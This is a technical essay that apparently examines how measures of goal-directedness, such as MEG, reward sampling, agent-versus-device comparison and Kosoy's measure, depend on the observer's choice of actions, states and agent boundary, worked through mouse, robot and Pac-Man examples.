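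The clearest test was a simulated house with four rooms, where an agent started in the bottom right corner and could earn a reward of 1 by reaching the top left within 100 steps. It could move up, down, left or right, but its list of actions contained "right" n times. With 35 copies, an agent choosing uniformly from the list moves right 92 per cent of the time. As n grew, agents trained with a standard method called soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start, while agents trained with the corrected version still reached it.

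Baram and colleagues created redundancy in Atari games by treating every pair of moves as a single action. In several games, a standard method gained nothing from the longer list of actions, while their method, which corrects for redundancy, did better, sometimes by a wide margin. In simulated robot bodies, the correction helped when rewards were sparse but made little difference when they were frequent. Duplicate actions therefore affect what a system learns as well as how an observer scores it, and a learner can correct for them without a hand-made list of equivalents.

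For transitions that involve chance, the bonus consists of the randomness of the action's own result and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that result from the policy's average result. Two actions with nearly the same effect therefore count almost as a single action. If MEG used the policy with the highest next-state entropy as its baseline, the sore paw would cause no jump, because the baseline mouse would still get the cheese half the time.

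The soft correction works only for actions with similar probabilities of reaching the same states. It doesn't help with the dimmer, because its hundred levels are different states and entropy does not depend on how similar states are. The baseline also depends on the list of outcomes. The highest-entropy mouse finds the third hole one time in ten if the record lists every hole, but one time in two if it lists only "third" and "other".

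### How the system moves when the goal is absent

All these baselines describe how an imaginary mouse would behave. A baseline can instead be measured with a real one, by taking the cheese away, releasing the same mouse in the same corridor for the same time, and recording how often it reaches the spot where the cheese would have been. If P is the distribution of outcomes with the cheese and R the distribution without it, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from R, D(P‖R).

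If the mouse reaches the spot four times in five with cheese and half the time without, the score is 0.19, the same as with the two-action list. Anyone could find both success rates by counting, so the score is the same whether the observer lists two ways of walking or twenty, or records the walk in one step or a hundred.

MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG can fail to distinguish a true goal from one that only happens to fit the observed behaviour. They similarly suggest, for future work, that observing how a system responds to interventions might separate the two. Removing the cheese is one such intervention.

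How the score responds to a change of description follows from a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If someone processes two distributions in the same way, the divergence between them can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. To see why, let x be a detailed record and y a coarser one that x determines. The divergence splits into two parts:

D(P‖R for x) = D(P‖R for y) + the average, over y, of the divergence of x within each value of y

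Both parts are at least 0, so merging outcomes can never raise the score. If relabelling loses no information, each y corresponds to a single x, so the second part is 0 and the score is unchanged.

Duplicate labels no longer change the score if the observer chooses between them the same way in both conditions, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to write "towards 1" or "towards 2". Recording the leading paw raises the score only if the cheese affects which paw leads. A mouse that always leads with its left paw, with or without cheese, still scores 0.19. If it always led with its left paw when there was cheese but used both paws equally when there was none, recording the paw would raise the score by log 2, to 0.89. Unlike the changes in MEG, this increase reflects an effect of the cheese on the mouse.

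Comparing the mouse's behaviour with and without cheese also removes the dependence on the number of steps in the walk example. Suppose that without cheese the mouse picks an end at random and walks straight there. The score is then 0.19 however many steps are recorded, because the mouse walks straight in both cases. A mouse that reaches the cheese only half the time scores 0, whereas its MEG score in the four-step encoding was 0.73 just because it walked straight.

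Changing the baseline does not fix the score for the rooms, because the random policy in the reward-sampling score turns right half the time, and replacing it with a measured frequency of one half would change nothing. The score rises to 1.98 because the random goals favour the room with more states. Using the divergence alone, without random goals, solves this. A robot that always goes right with the lamp present, but only half the time with it removed, then scores log 2, or 0.69, if the record shows only the room.

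The pacing robot scores 2.77 over four decisions if it would otherwise stay or leave at random. Adding a clock or an odometer to the record doesn't change the score, because the route already determines their readings. If the robot also paces when there is nothing to guard, it scores 0.

### Continuous time

Finer records can still raise the divergence, but in a simple model of movement it doesn't grow without limit as the time steps shrink. Suppose that without cheese, a mouse moves randomly with no average drift, and the variance of its position grows by σ² per second. With cheese, it has the same random movement but also moves towards the cheese at an average speed u. Its movement in a step of length δt is then normally distributed with variance σ²δt in both conditions, and with mean uδt with cheese and 0 without.

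The divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. One step therefore contributes

(uδt)² / (2σ²δt) = u²δt / (2σ²)

There are T/δt steps in T seconds, so δt cancels from the total:

D = u²T / (2σ²)

If the speed changes, u²T becomes the integral of u² over time. With a drift of 1 and noise of 1 over two seconds, the score is 1 nat, whether the time is divided into 20 steps of a tenth of a second that contribute 0.05 each or 200 steps of a hundredth that contribute 0.005 each. MEG for a mouse that never misses instead grows by 0.69 nats with every step, and would reach 139 nats after 200 steps.

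The formula comes from control theory, where Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov use it as the cost of steering a system away from its undisturbed motion. The cost is high where the noise is small, because a movement that would rarely happen by chance requires more control.

A constant drift is a special case because the final position alone gives the full 1 nat. Suppose instead that the mouse moves right for one second and left for the next. A single two-second step shows no net drift and gives 0 nats, while two one-second steps give 0.5 each. Shorter steps keep the total at 1, so the coarse record is wrong, and refining it leads to a definite value.

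The noise must also be the same in both conditions. If the smell of cheese makes the mouse jitter 10 per cent more but causes no drift, each step contributes about 0.0097 nats regardless of its length. Over two seconds, the total is 1.9 nats with steps of 0.01 seconds and 19 nats with steps of 0.001 seconds. The score again depends on the camera's frame rate, and it measures only agitation.

### Choosing the reference

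An experimenter who takes the cheese away has to put something in its place, and the score depends on what the mouse does then. With nothing to eat, the mouse might fall asleep in the middle of the corridor and reach the spot one time in twenty. If it reached the spot four times in five with the cheese there, it scores 1.91. But if the spot happens to be warm, the mouse may go there four times in five even without the cheese, and the score is 0. The experimenter could also leave the cheese and feed the mouse beforehand, to test whether the mouse goes there out of hunger and isn't just following a smell. A trained neural network may have no equivalent of the cheese to remove, and comparing it with the network before training would measure the effect of all its training at once.

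Still, this choice is easier to examine than a list of actions. The experimenter can describe the warm spot, someone else can cool it, and both can watch what the mouse does. There is no such test for whether "towards" is one action or two.

Rarely visited spots make the score hard to estimate. If the mouse never reaches a spot in 20 walks without cheese, the observed frequency is 0 and the divergence is infinite. But a true frequency as high as 14 per cent would still produce no visits in 20 walks about one time in twenty, and it would give a score of only 1.1 nats. Twenty walks therefore support little more than the claim that the score is at least about 1.1 nats.

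We also still have to choose how much detail to record about the outcomes. The pacing robot scores 2.77 if the record contains the full sequence of rooms, 0.98 if it contains only the time spent in each room, and 0.69 if it contains only the final room. If the robot in the other example always sets its dimmer to the same one of 100 levels, but would otherwise use them all equally, recording the level adds log 100, or 4.6 nats. The data-processing inequality guarantees that a coarser record can't give a higher score, but it doesn't determine which record to use.

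The divergence also doesn't show which way behaviour departs from the baseline. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five scores the same 0.19 as one that seeks it, and a robot that follows a fixed series of coin tosses scores the same 2.77 as one on patrol. An iron ball also scores 0.19 if it rolls to one end of the corridor four times in five with a magnet there and half the time without one. In each case the score shows that something influenced the movement.

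Bringing back a utility function U restores the direction. Weighting each outcome in the reference by exp(β · U) gives a counterpart of the soft-optimal policy, and the score becomes

max over β of ( β · E_P(U) − log E_R(exp(β · U)) )

where E_P and E_R are averages with and without the supposed goal. This depends only on how much utility the system gets in the two conditions, so lists of actions and lengths of time steps drop out unless U refers to them. It gives 0.19 for the mouse and cheese. For the pacing robot, it gives 0 if U counts visits to one of the rooms and 2.77 if U counts crossings. A positive β means that the system gets more of U than it would without the goal, and a negative β that it gets less. The iron ball still scores 0.19 for being near the magnet.

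## Whether any score can be free of the encoding

Taking the cheese away gives a baseline that does not depend on the list of actions, but the experimenter still has to decide what to record and what to put in the cheese's place. A more ambitious approach would avoid such decisions altogether, perhaps by considering all encodings together, measuring goals by the length of a program, or taking the encoding from how the system is built. If none of these works, we can accept that every score is relative to an encoding and ask whether some encodings are better than others.

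### The lowest and the highest score

An observer could calculate the score in every possible encoding and report only the lowest or the highest. That score wouldn't depend on the observer's choice of encoding, but it would also be the same whatever the mouse did.

For a single decision, MEG depends only on the mouse's success rate p and the base rate q, and we have seen that the choice of list can give the 4-in-5 mouse almost any score from 0 upwards. Every other mouse has the same range. A mouse that never misses scores log(1/q), which approaches 0 as the observer lists more ways of reaching the cheese and grows without limit as the observer lists more ways of going away. A mouse that never gets the cheese scores log(1/(1 − q)), which grows without limit in the first case and approaches 0 in the second.

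The reward-sampling score has the same problem. For the robot choosing between two rooms, dividing the rooms can move the score for going left or right anywhere between 0 and 2.

An average over encodings looks more promising. Suppose the observer draws a list at random from a distribution that treats the two directions alike, so that three ways towards the cheese and one away is as likely as the reverse. Averaging the formula for MEG then gives

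average score = C − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the mouse's success or failure, and C is the average of −log q over the lists. If the number of ways in each direction is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, C is 0.74 and the 4-in-5 mouse averages 0.24. If each number is equally likely to be anything up to some very high limit, C approaches 0.89 and the same mouse averages 0.39. Distributions that favour lopsided lists can make C as large as we like.

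The order of the mice no longer changes, which is an improvement. But the average ranks them only by how consistent they are, so the mouse that succeeds half the time always comes last. The base rate is again one half because the observer chose a symmetric distribution.

### Agents compared with devices

Dennett compared the goal hypothesis with a mechanical prediction, whereas MEG and the reward-sampling score compare it with chance. *Agents and Devices* returns to a mechanical alternative, which it calls a device. A device is any rule that gives a probability for each output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent has a utility function and is predicted to usually take one of the best actions and otherwise make a mistake, with an unknown error rate ε.

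Each side of the comparison is a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all its members. Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed behaviour, and M_g the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. If the two were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau, McGill and Legg tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices react to the kind of cell ahead and to the last move, which gives 24 situations and more than 10^14 fixed rules. Each of their agents has one of the four balloons as its goal. The table shows −log M_d and −log M_g in nats for some of the paths. The lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

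| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 (30.3 if goals can change) |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Going straight to the magenta balloon favours describing the system as an agent rather than a device by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach by any simple reaction. The system that changes direction looks like a device if the observer assumes that agents must keep one goal, but very much like an agent if the observer allows them to switch goals.

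Describing the random path as a fair four-way draw at every step would take 138.6 nats, fewer than either explanation takes. The comparison has no category for chance, so it assigns a probability of 0.92 to the random system being a device.

Both hypotheses use the same list of actions, so much of the list's effect on this score cancels out. To illustrate, we can apply the formulas from the grid experiment to the mouse. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese on eight walks out of ten, and the device detects only that a walk has begun. With two actions, an agent that usually gets the cheese and a device that usually goes "towards" make identical predictions, so the odds between them are even.

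If "towards" is listed twice, as two labels for the same movement, and the observer uses each label four times, the odds become 1.6 to 1 in favour of the agent. After a hundred walks in the same proportions, they are 4.5 to 1. This effect is much smaller than under MEG, where the same split changes the odds against random action by a factor of about three million over a hundred walks.

If the labels record which paw leads, and the mouse always leads with its left, ten walks favour the device over the desire for cheese by 43 to 1, because a rule can easily include "left paw first", while the desire for cheese doesn't explain which paw leads. It is sensible for the score to reflect a real regularity, but it's odd that a paw preference should count against the mouse having a goal.

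Shorter time steps also change the odds between agent and device less than they change the odds against uniformly random action. Suppose a system crosses an open floor in a straight line, only one of its four moves brings it closer to its goal, and nothing in its view changes on the way. If the observer records the crossing as T steps and there is only one candidate goal, the odds in favour of the agent over the device are (T + 2)(T + 3)/6, which is 26 to 1 for ten steps and about 1,750 to 1 for a hundred. The odds against uniformly random action are about a million to 1 for ten steps and 10^60 to 1 for a hundred. In a corridor with only two moves, the odds between agent and device stay even however many steps the observer records.

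This is partly because a device can learn the rule "keep going" within a few steps, and from then on it predicts the walk almost as well as the agent does. Moving the cheese separates the hypotheses better. If the cheese is on each side equally often and the mouse never misses, the device needs a rule for each side, while a single goal covers both. Ten walks then favour the agent by 3.3 to 1, and a hundred by 26 to 1.

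### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A general method needs a way to weight every goal and every device that anyone could describe. *Agents and Devices* suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives a rule weight 2^(−ℓ) if the program that computes it is ℓ bits long. With this prior, dividing a kitchen into a hundred tiles hardly affects the goal of being in the kitchen, because a few extra bits are enough to specify which tiles belong to it. If complexity were measured instead by counting the non-zero entries in a reward table, the same division would make this simple goal count as very complicated.

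Program length depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. Anyone can write an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. It also holds with the languages swapped, usually with a different constant. The constants are the same for every x, so they matter less and less as x becomes more complex. Much the same applies to encodings. If a short program can translate one list of states and actions into another, a goal can be only slightly longer in one than in the other.

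The theorem puts no limit on c, and for the mouse c is likely to be far larger than anything we could measure. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, enough for only about 125 characters of ordinary text. With the two-action list, each walk by the 4-in-5 mouse provides 0.28 bits of evidence against random action, so it would take about 3,600 walks to provide 1,000 bits. Until then, a change of language could outweigh all the observer's evidence, so the guarantee means little for an example as small as the corridor.

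The constant also limits the comparison of agents with devices. A long enough device program can contain an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out what an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* notes that describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of this interpreter, c bits, to the description. As a result, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. In a language with planning built in, c would be close to 0, and no behaviour could look much more like an agent's than a device's.

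Orseau, McGill and Legg propose a prior that also penalises computing time, so a device that imitates a planner receives a large penalty. Their agents receive no such penalty for planning, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function, from ℓ bits to 2ℓ. That may work well in practice, but no fact about the system being observed determines how large the extra penalty should be.

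### Simple goals that are hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy uses program length differently. Her measure asks whether a simple goal requires a complicated policy. A policy π has a score of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here K is the length of the shortest program, and policies "do well" when their expected U under the beliefs ζ is high. The middle term penalises beliefs that depart from ζ₀, a universal prior that favours simple environments.

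This prevents an observer from crediting every robot with the goal of doing exactly what it does. Suppose a robot follows a fixed list of 1,000 coin tosses. A utility function that rewards this route has to contain the list, so it takes about as many bits as the policy, and g is about 0. A robot that paces between two rooms also gets about 0, because a very short program is enough to produce pacing. With a clock in the state, MEG would give both robots the maximum score.

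A Go program is a better candidate for a high score. *Agents and Devices* gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, although the goal of winning at Go takes only a few lines to state. But if the score ignores computing time, a short program can play perfectly by checking every possible continuation, so the goal doesn't require a long policy. Kosoy therefore also has a version that penalises the use of time and memory, both while a policy runs and while it is being prepared. Exhaustive search then incurs an extremely large penalty, and the network's weights count as work that a competent player cannot avoid. The observer has to set the penalties for time and memory, though raising them can lower a score by no more than a constant.

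Kosoy's score also changes by at most a constant between universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers able to run any program. This is an advantage over an earlier measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance across all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. Under that measure, a bad choice of machine can make the top-scoring agent repeat one action forever, because the choice gives heavy weight to environments where any other action leads to disaster.

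But the constant can again be as large as we like. We can modify any ordinary machine so that U and ζ have programs of two bits each, while every other program needs N extra bits at the start. The new machine is still universal, and it raises g by roughly N. A different modification could give the policy a two-bit program and bring g below 0 for the same goal. Xu and Rivera report that computing Kosoy's later definition involves a maximum over all universal Turing machines as well as all utility functions. In the formula above, such a maximum would be infinite unless we restricted the machines, for the same reason that the mouse's highest score is infinite.

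All of these definitions take the inputs and outputs as given. *Agents and Devices* assumes a clearly identified system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step, and Kosoy starts with a set of actions and a set of observations. Renaming a mouse's movements adds little to program length, but an observer must first decide whether the mouse's output is a direction, a pattern of footfalls or the firing of its motor neurons. These records contain different information, and no program can recover the footfalls from the direction alone.

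Kosoy has also worked on a physicalist approach, in which the agent is a program running in the physical world. That could remove the need to choose the agent's boundary in advance. It would still need a rule for when a physical process counts as running a particular program, and the program would still have outputs. For the mouse, the question would then be which program its brain is running, which is no easier to answer.

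### An encoding fixed by the system

Someone who builds an AI system usually knows its inputs and outputs. Alex Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that these determine which encoding to use. A trained policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. If the next observation depends only on the present observation and action, then the policy's encoding of them, together with how the environment behaves, defines an MDP.

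Turner's example is Pac-Man, where the game ends if the red ghost catches the player. Most reward functions favour staying alive because that leaves more states available. An observer might object that the game-over screen is really five googolplex different states, in which case most reward functions would favour dying at once. Turner agrees that this would follow, but says the claim about the states is false and that anyone can check it. The program has one such screen, and no reward based on what the program receives could differ between the supposed versions.

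This is a strong reply to invented states, but a weaker one to the objection that a modeller could choose a different program. A designer could feed Pac-Man's policy the raw screen, a list of positions, or just the words "safe" and "in danger". Critics therefore say the subjective choice has moved to the architecture. Turner can answer that we want predictions about the systems people actually build, and each of those has a definite architecture. That seems right for predicting what a trained system will do.

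The architecture's encoding may still be a poor one for measuring goal-directedness. Suppose a taxi's policy has six outputs, exactly one of which is best at each step. Each step then adds log 6, or 1.79, to its MEG. If we add a seventh output that also drives north, a step adds only log(7/2), or 1.25, when north is best, and log 7, or 1.95, otherwise. We can use Turner's argument to decide which numbers to use for each taxi, but two taxis that drive identically still get different scores because one has a redundant output.

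A language model's known interface is the token. Measuring goal-directedness over tokens gives the scores from the refund example, in which nearly all the nats came from writing intelligible English. The shop wants to know about the model's goals for refunds, but the token interface has no separate output for refunds.

The interface can also contain a record of the past. Turner quotes an objection about a student who writes down everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, so the possible futures form a regular tree and every state has equal power. A trained network's state may include such a record without anyone intending it. If its screen shows a running clock or its camera can see its own tracks, the architecture makes them part of the state.

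Adding detail to the states need not change the score if we know which encoding the goals depend on. Suppose we draw rewards for the states without the blog, then give each more detailed state the reward of the old state it belongs to. The same policies are then optimal as often as before. Similarly, if each of the robot's lamp settings inherits its room's reward, going right is best half the time and scores 1, however many settings there are. A defender could justify this method by saying that most sensible goals ignore the blog. But we can't tell from the architecture which encoding the goals depend on, and a robot might care about the lamp.

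Even for a trained network, it can be unclear where the system ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network and a random number generator. We could count both as part of the agent, or count only the last few layers of the network and treat everything else as the agent's environment.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment can change a MEG score even when the designer's wiring diagram stays the same. Suppose a mechanical mouse draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes towards the cheese if the number is below 0.8. If the number generator counts as part of the mouse, the mouse's policy is random, and it scores 0.19 even when the target variables are its actions and all its observations. If the generator counts as part of the environment, the number is one of the mouse's observations, so its policy is fully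 predictable and it scores 0.69 under the same rule for choosing targets. If the only target is cheese, it scores 0.19 in both cases.

Animals have no wiring diagram that labels certain signals as actions. Studying a mouse's nerves could show how quickly it can change direction, which would rule out some lists of actions. But its brain sends signals to muscles, muscles move paws, and paws move the mouse. Physiology describes each stage but doesn't determine which one counts as the action. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of their surroundings, depending on how they are using it.

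A software agent can also gain new actions partway through a task. Suppose an agent has four commands and always gives the uniquely best one, and so scores 13.9 over ten steps. Halfway through, an engineer connects a tool with twelve more commands, and the agent ignores all of them. The score rises to 20.8 if none of the new commands does anything useful, but falls to 8.0 if all twelve duplicate the best command. In both cases the architecture has changed, so Turner's argument gives a definite encoding before and after, but the agent behaves exactly as it would have without the tool.

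### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* treats agency as inherently relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments that allows an observer to decide whether a system meets each condition for agency. The paper gives four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. It claims that all four depend on the frame.

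Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, as the examples of the stick and the random number generator suggest. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal account, even in cases that seem clear. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we would normally say that the movement began with the ball and its operator, whereas a bird seems to flap its own wings.

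Kenton and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, acknowledge that whether their algorithm finds an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables. Their idea, as Xu and Rivera summarise it, is that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. To apply this to the mouse, a model needs a variable for the consequences, such as which end of the corridor has the cheese. If the model contains only the mouse's position and the time of day, an experimenter can't vary the consequences and so can't detect the mouse's ability to respond to them.

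For goals, the paper gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to roll downhill, and we need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. For adaptation, the paper considers a policy that maps each situation to an action. The policy adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense of changing the mapping itself.

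The paper acknowledges that its argument is philosophical and that it offers neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. It infers that agency depends on the frame because each of the four conditions for agency does. This doesn't follow in general, because agency requires all four conditions at once. A rock, for example, might count as adaptive only in frames where it has no meaningful goal, in which case it would not be an agent in any frame. To show that a system's agency depends on the frame, we need one acceptable frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it fails at least one. Such frames may well exist for a thermostat, but the paper makes the claim for any system.

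Following Dennett, the paper suggests choosing between frames by how well they help us predict or explain what the system does, though this is only a possible criterion, and the paper leaves open which principles of this kind are defensible. The mouse example shows that prediction can settle only part of the choice.

To compare encodings fairly, we have to fix what they should predict. Otherwise an encoding that records nothing would be the best, because its predictions are never wrong. Suppose the task is to predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. Refitting β for each of the five lists of actions brings the predicted success rate to 0.8, so all five lists predict equally well, even though their MEG scores range from 0 to 0.46.

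An observer can use predictions to rule out an inconsistent list. Suppose the observer lists one way in each direction on half of the walks, and nine ways towards the cheese and one away on the rest. The mouse still succeeds four times in five on both kinds of walk, but a single β has to fit both lists. The best fit predicts a success rate of 0.66 on the first kind and 0.94 on the second. Its log-likelihood is 0.088 nats per walk lower than with a consistent list, so after a hundred walks the odds favour the consistent list by over 6,000 to 1. An observer can therefore have good evidence that one encoding is worse than another, even with no evidence about which consistent list to use.

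### Three claims about encodings

People who call goal-directedness relative may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different argument: that scores vary with the encoding, that no score could be free of it, or that no encoding is better than any other.

The arithmetic in the mouse and rooms examples is enough to show that MEG and the reward-sampling score vary with the encoding. But some surprising differences in scores have other causes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in the first state can get very different scores in the same MDP, because they then spend their time in different states.

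The claim that no useful score can be free of the encoding, taken literally, has a short proof. We can describe any system with a single state and a single action, so that at every step it takes that action and stays in that state. This description is useless but accurate, and it meets the conditions for describing the same physical behaviour because everything it records has probability 1. In this encoding, a mouse that loves cheese, a mouse that hates it and a stone are identical. Any score that has the same value in every accurate encoding must therefore be the same for all three, at least if we watch them for the same number of steps.

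The proof depends on allowing encodings that leave out the cheese. If every encoding must record whether the mouse gets the cheese, some useful quantities are the same whichever list of actions we use. These include the success rate of 0.8 and its divergence from the rate at which the mouse reaches the same spot when the cheese is gone. But a score that is the same for every list cannot take its baseline from the list. If splitting an action never changes the score, we can merge all the ways towards the cheese into one action and all the ways away from it into another without changing the score. The score can therefore depend on how often the mouse succeeds, but not on how many actions the observer listed. The baseline for chance has to come from an experiment or from a convention, such as always treating success and failure as equally likely.

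*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives reasons to think that judging agency always involves a choice of this kind. It also calls the choice arbitrary, which is a stronger claim, and one the paper seems to leave open by considering rules for selecting frames. Some encodings are better than others. It is wrong to count Pac-Man's game-over screen as five googolplex states, or to list turning round as an action for a mouse in a narrow tube, and a list of actions that changes from walk to walk makes worse predictions. An observer who has ruled out all of these still has to choose between the lists with one, two or nine ways towards the cheese, which make equally good predictions.
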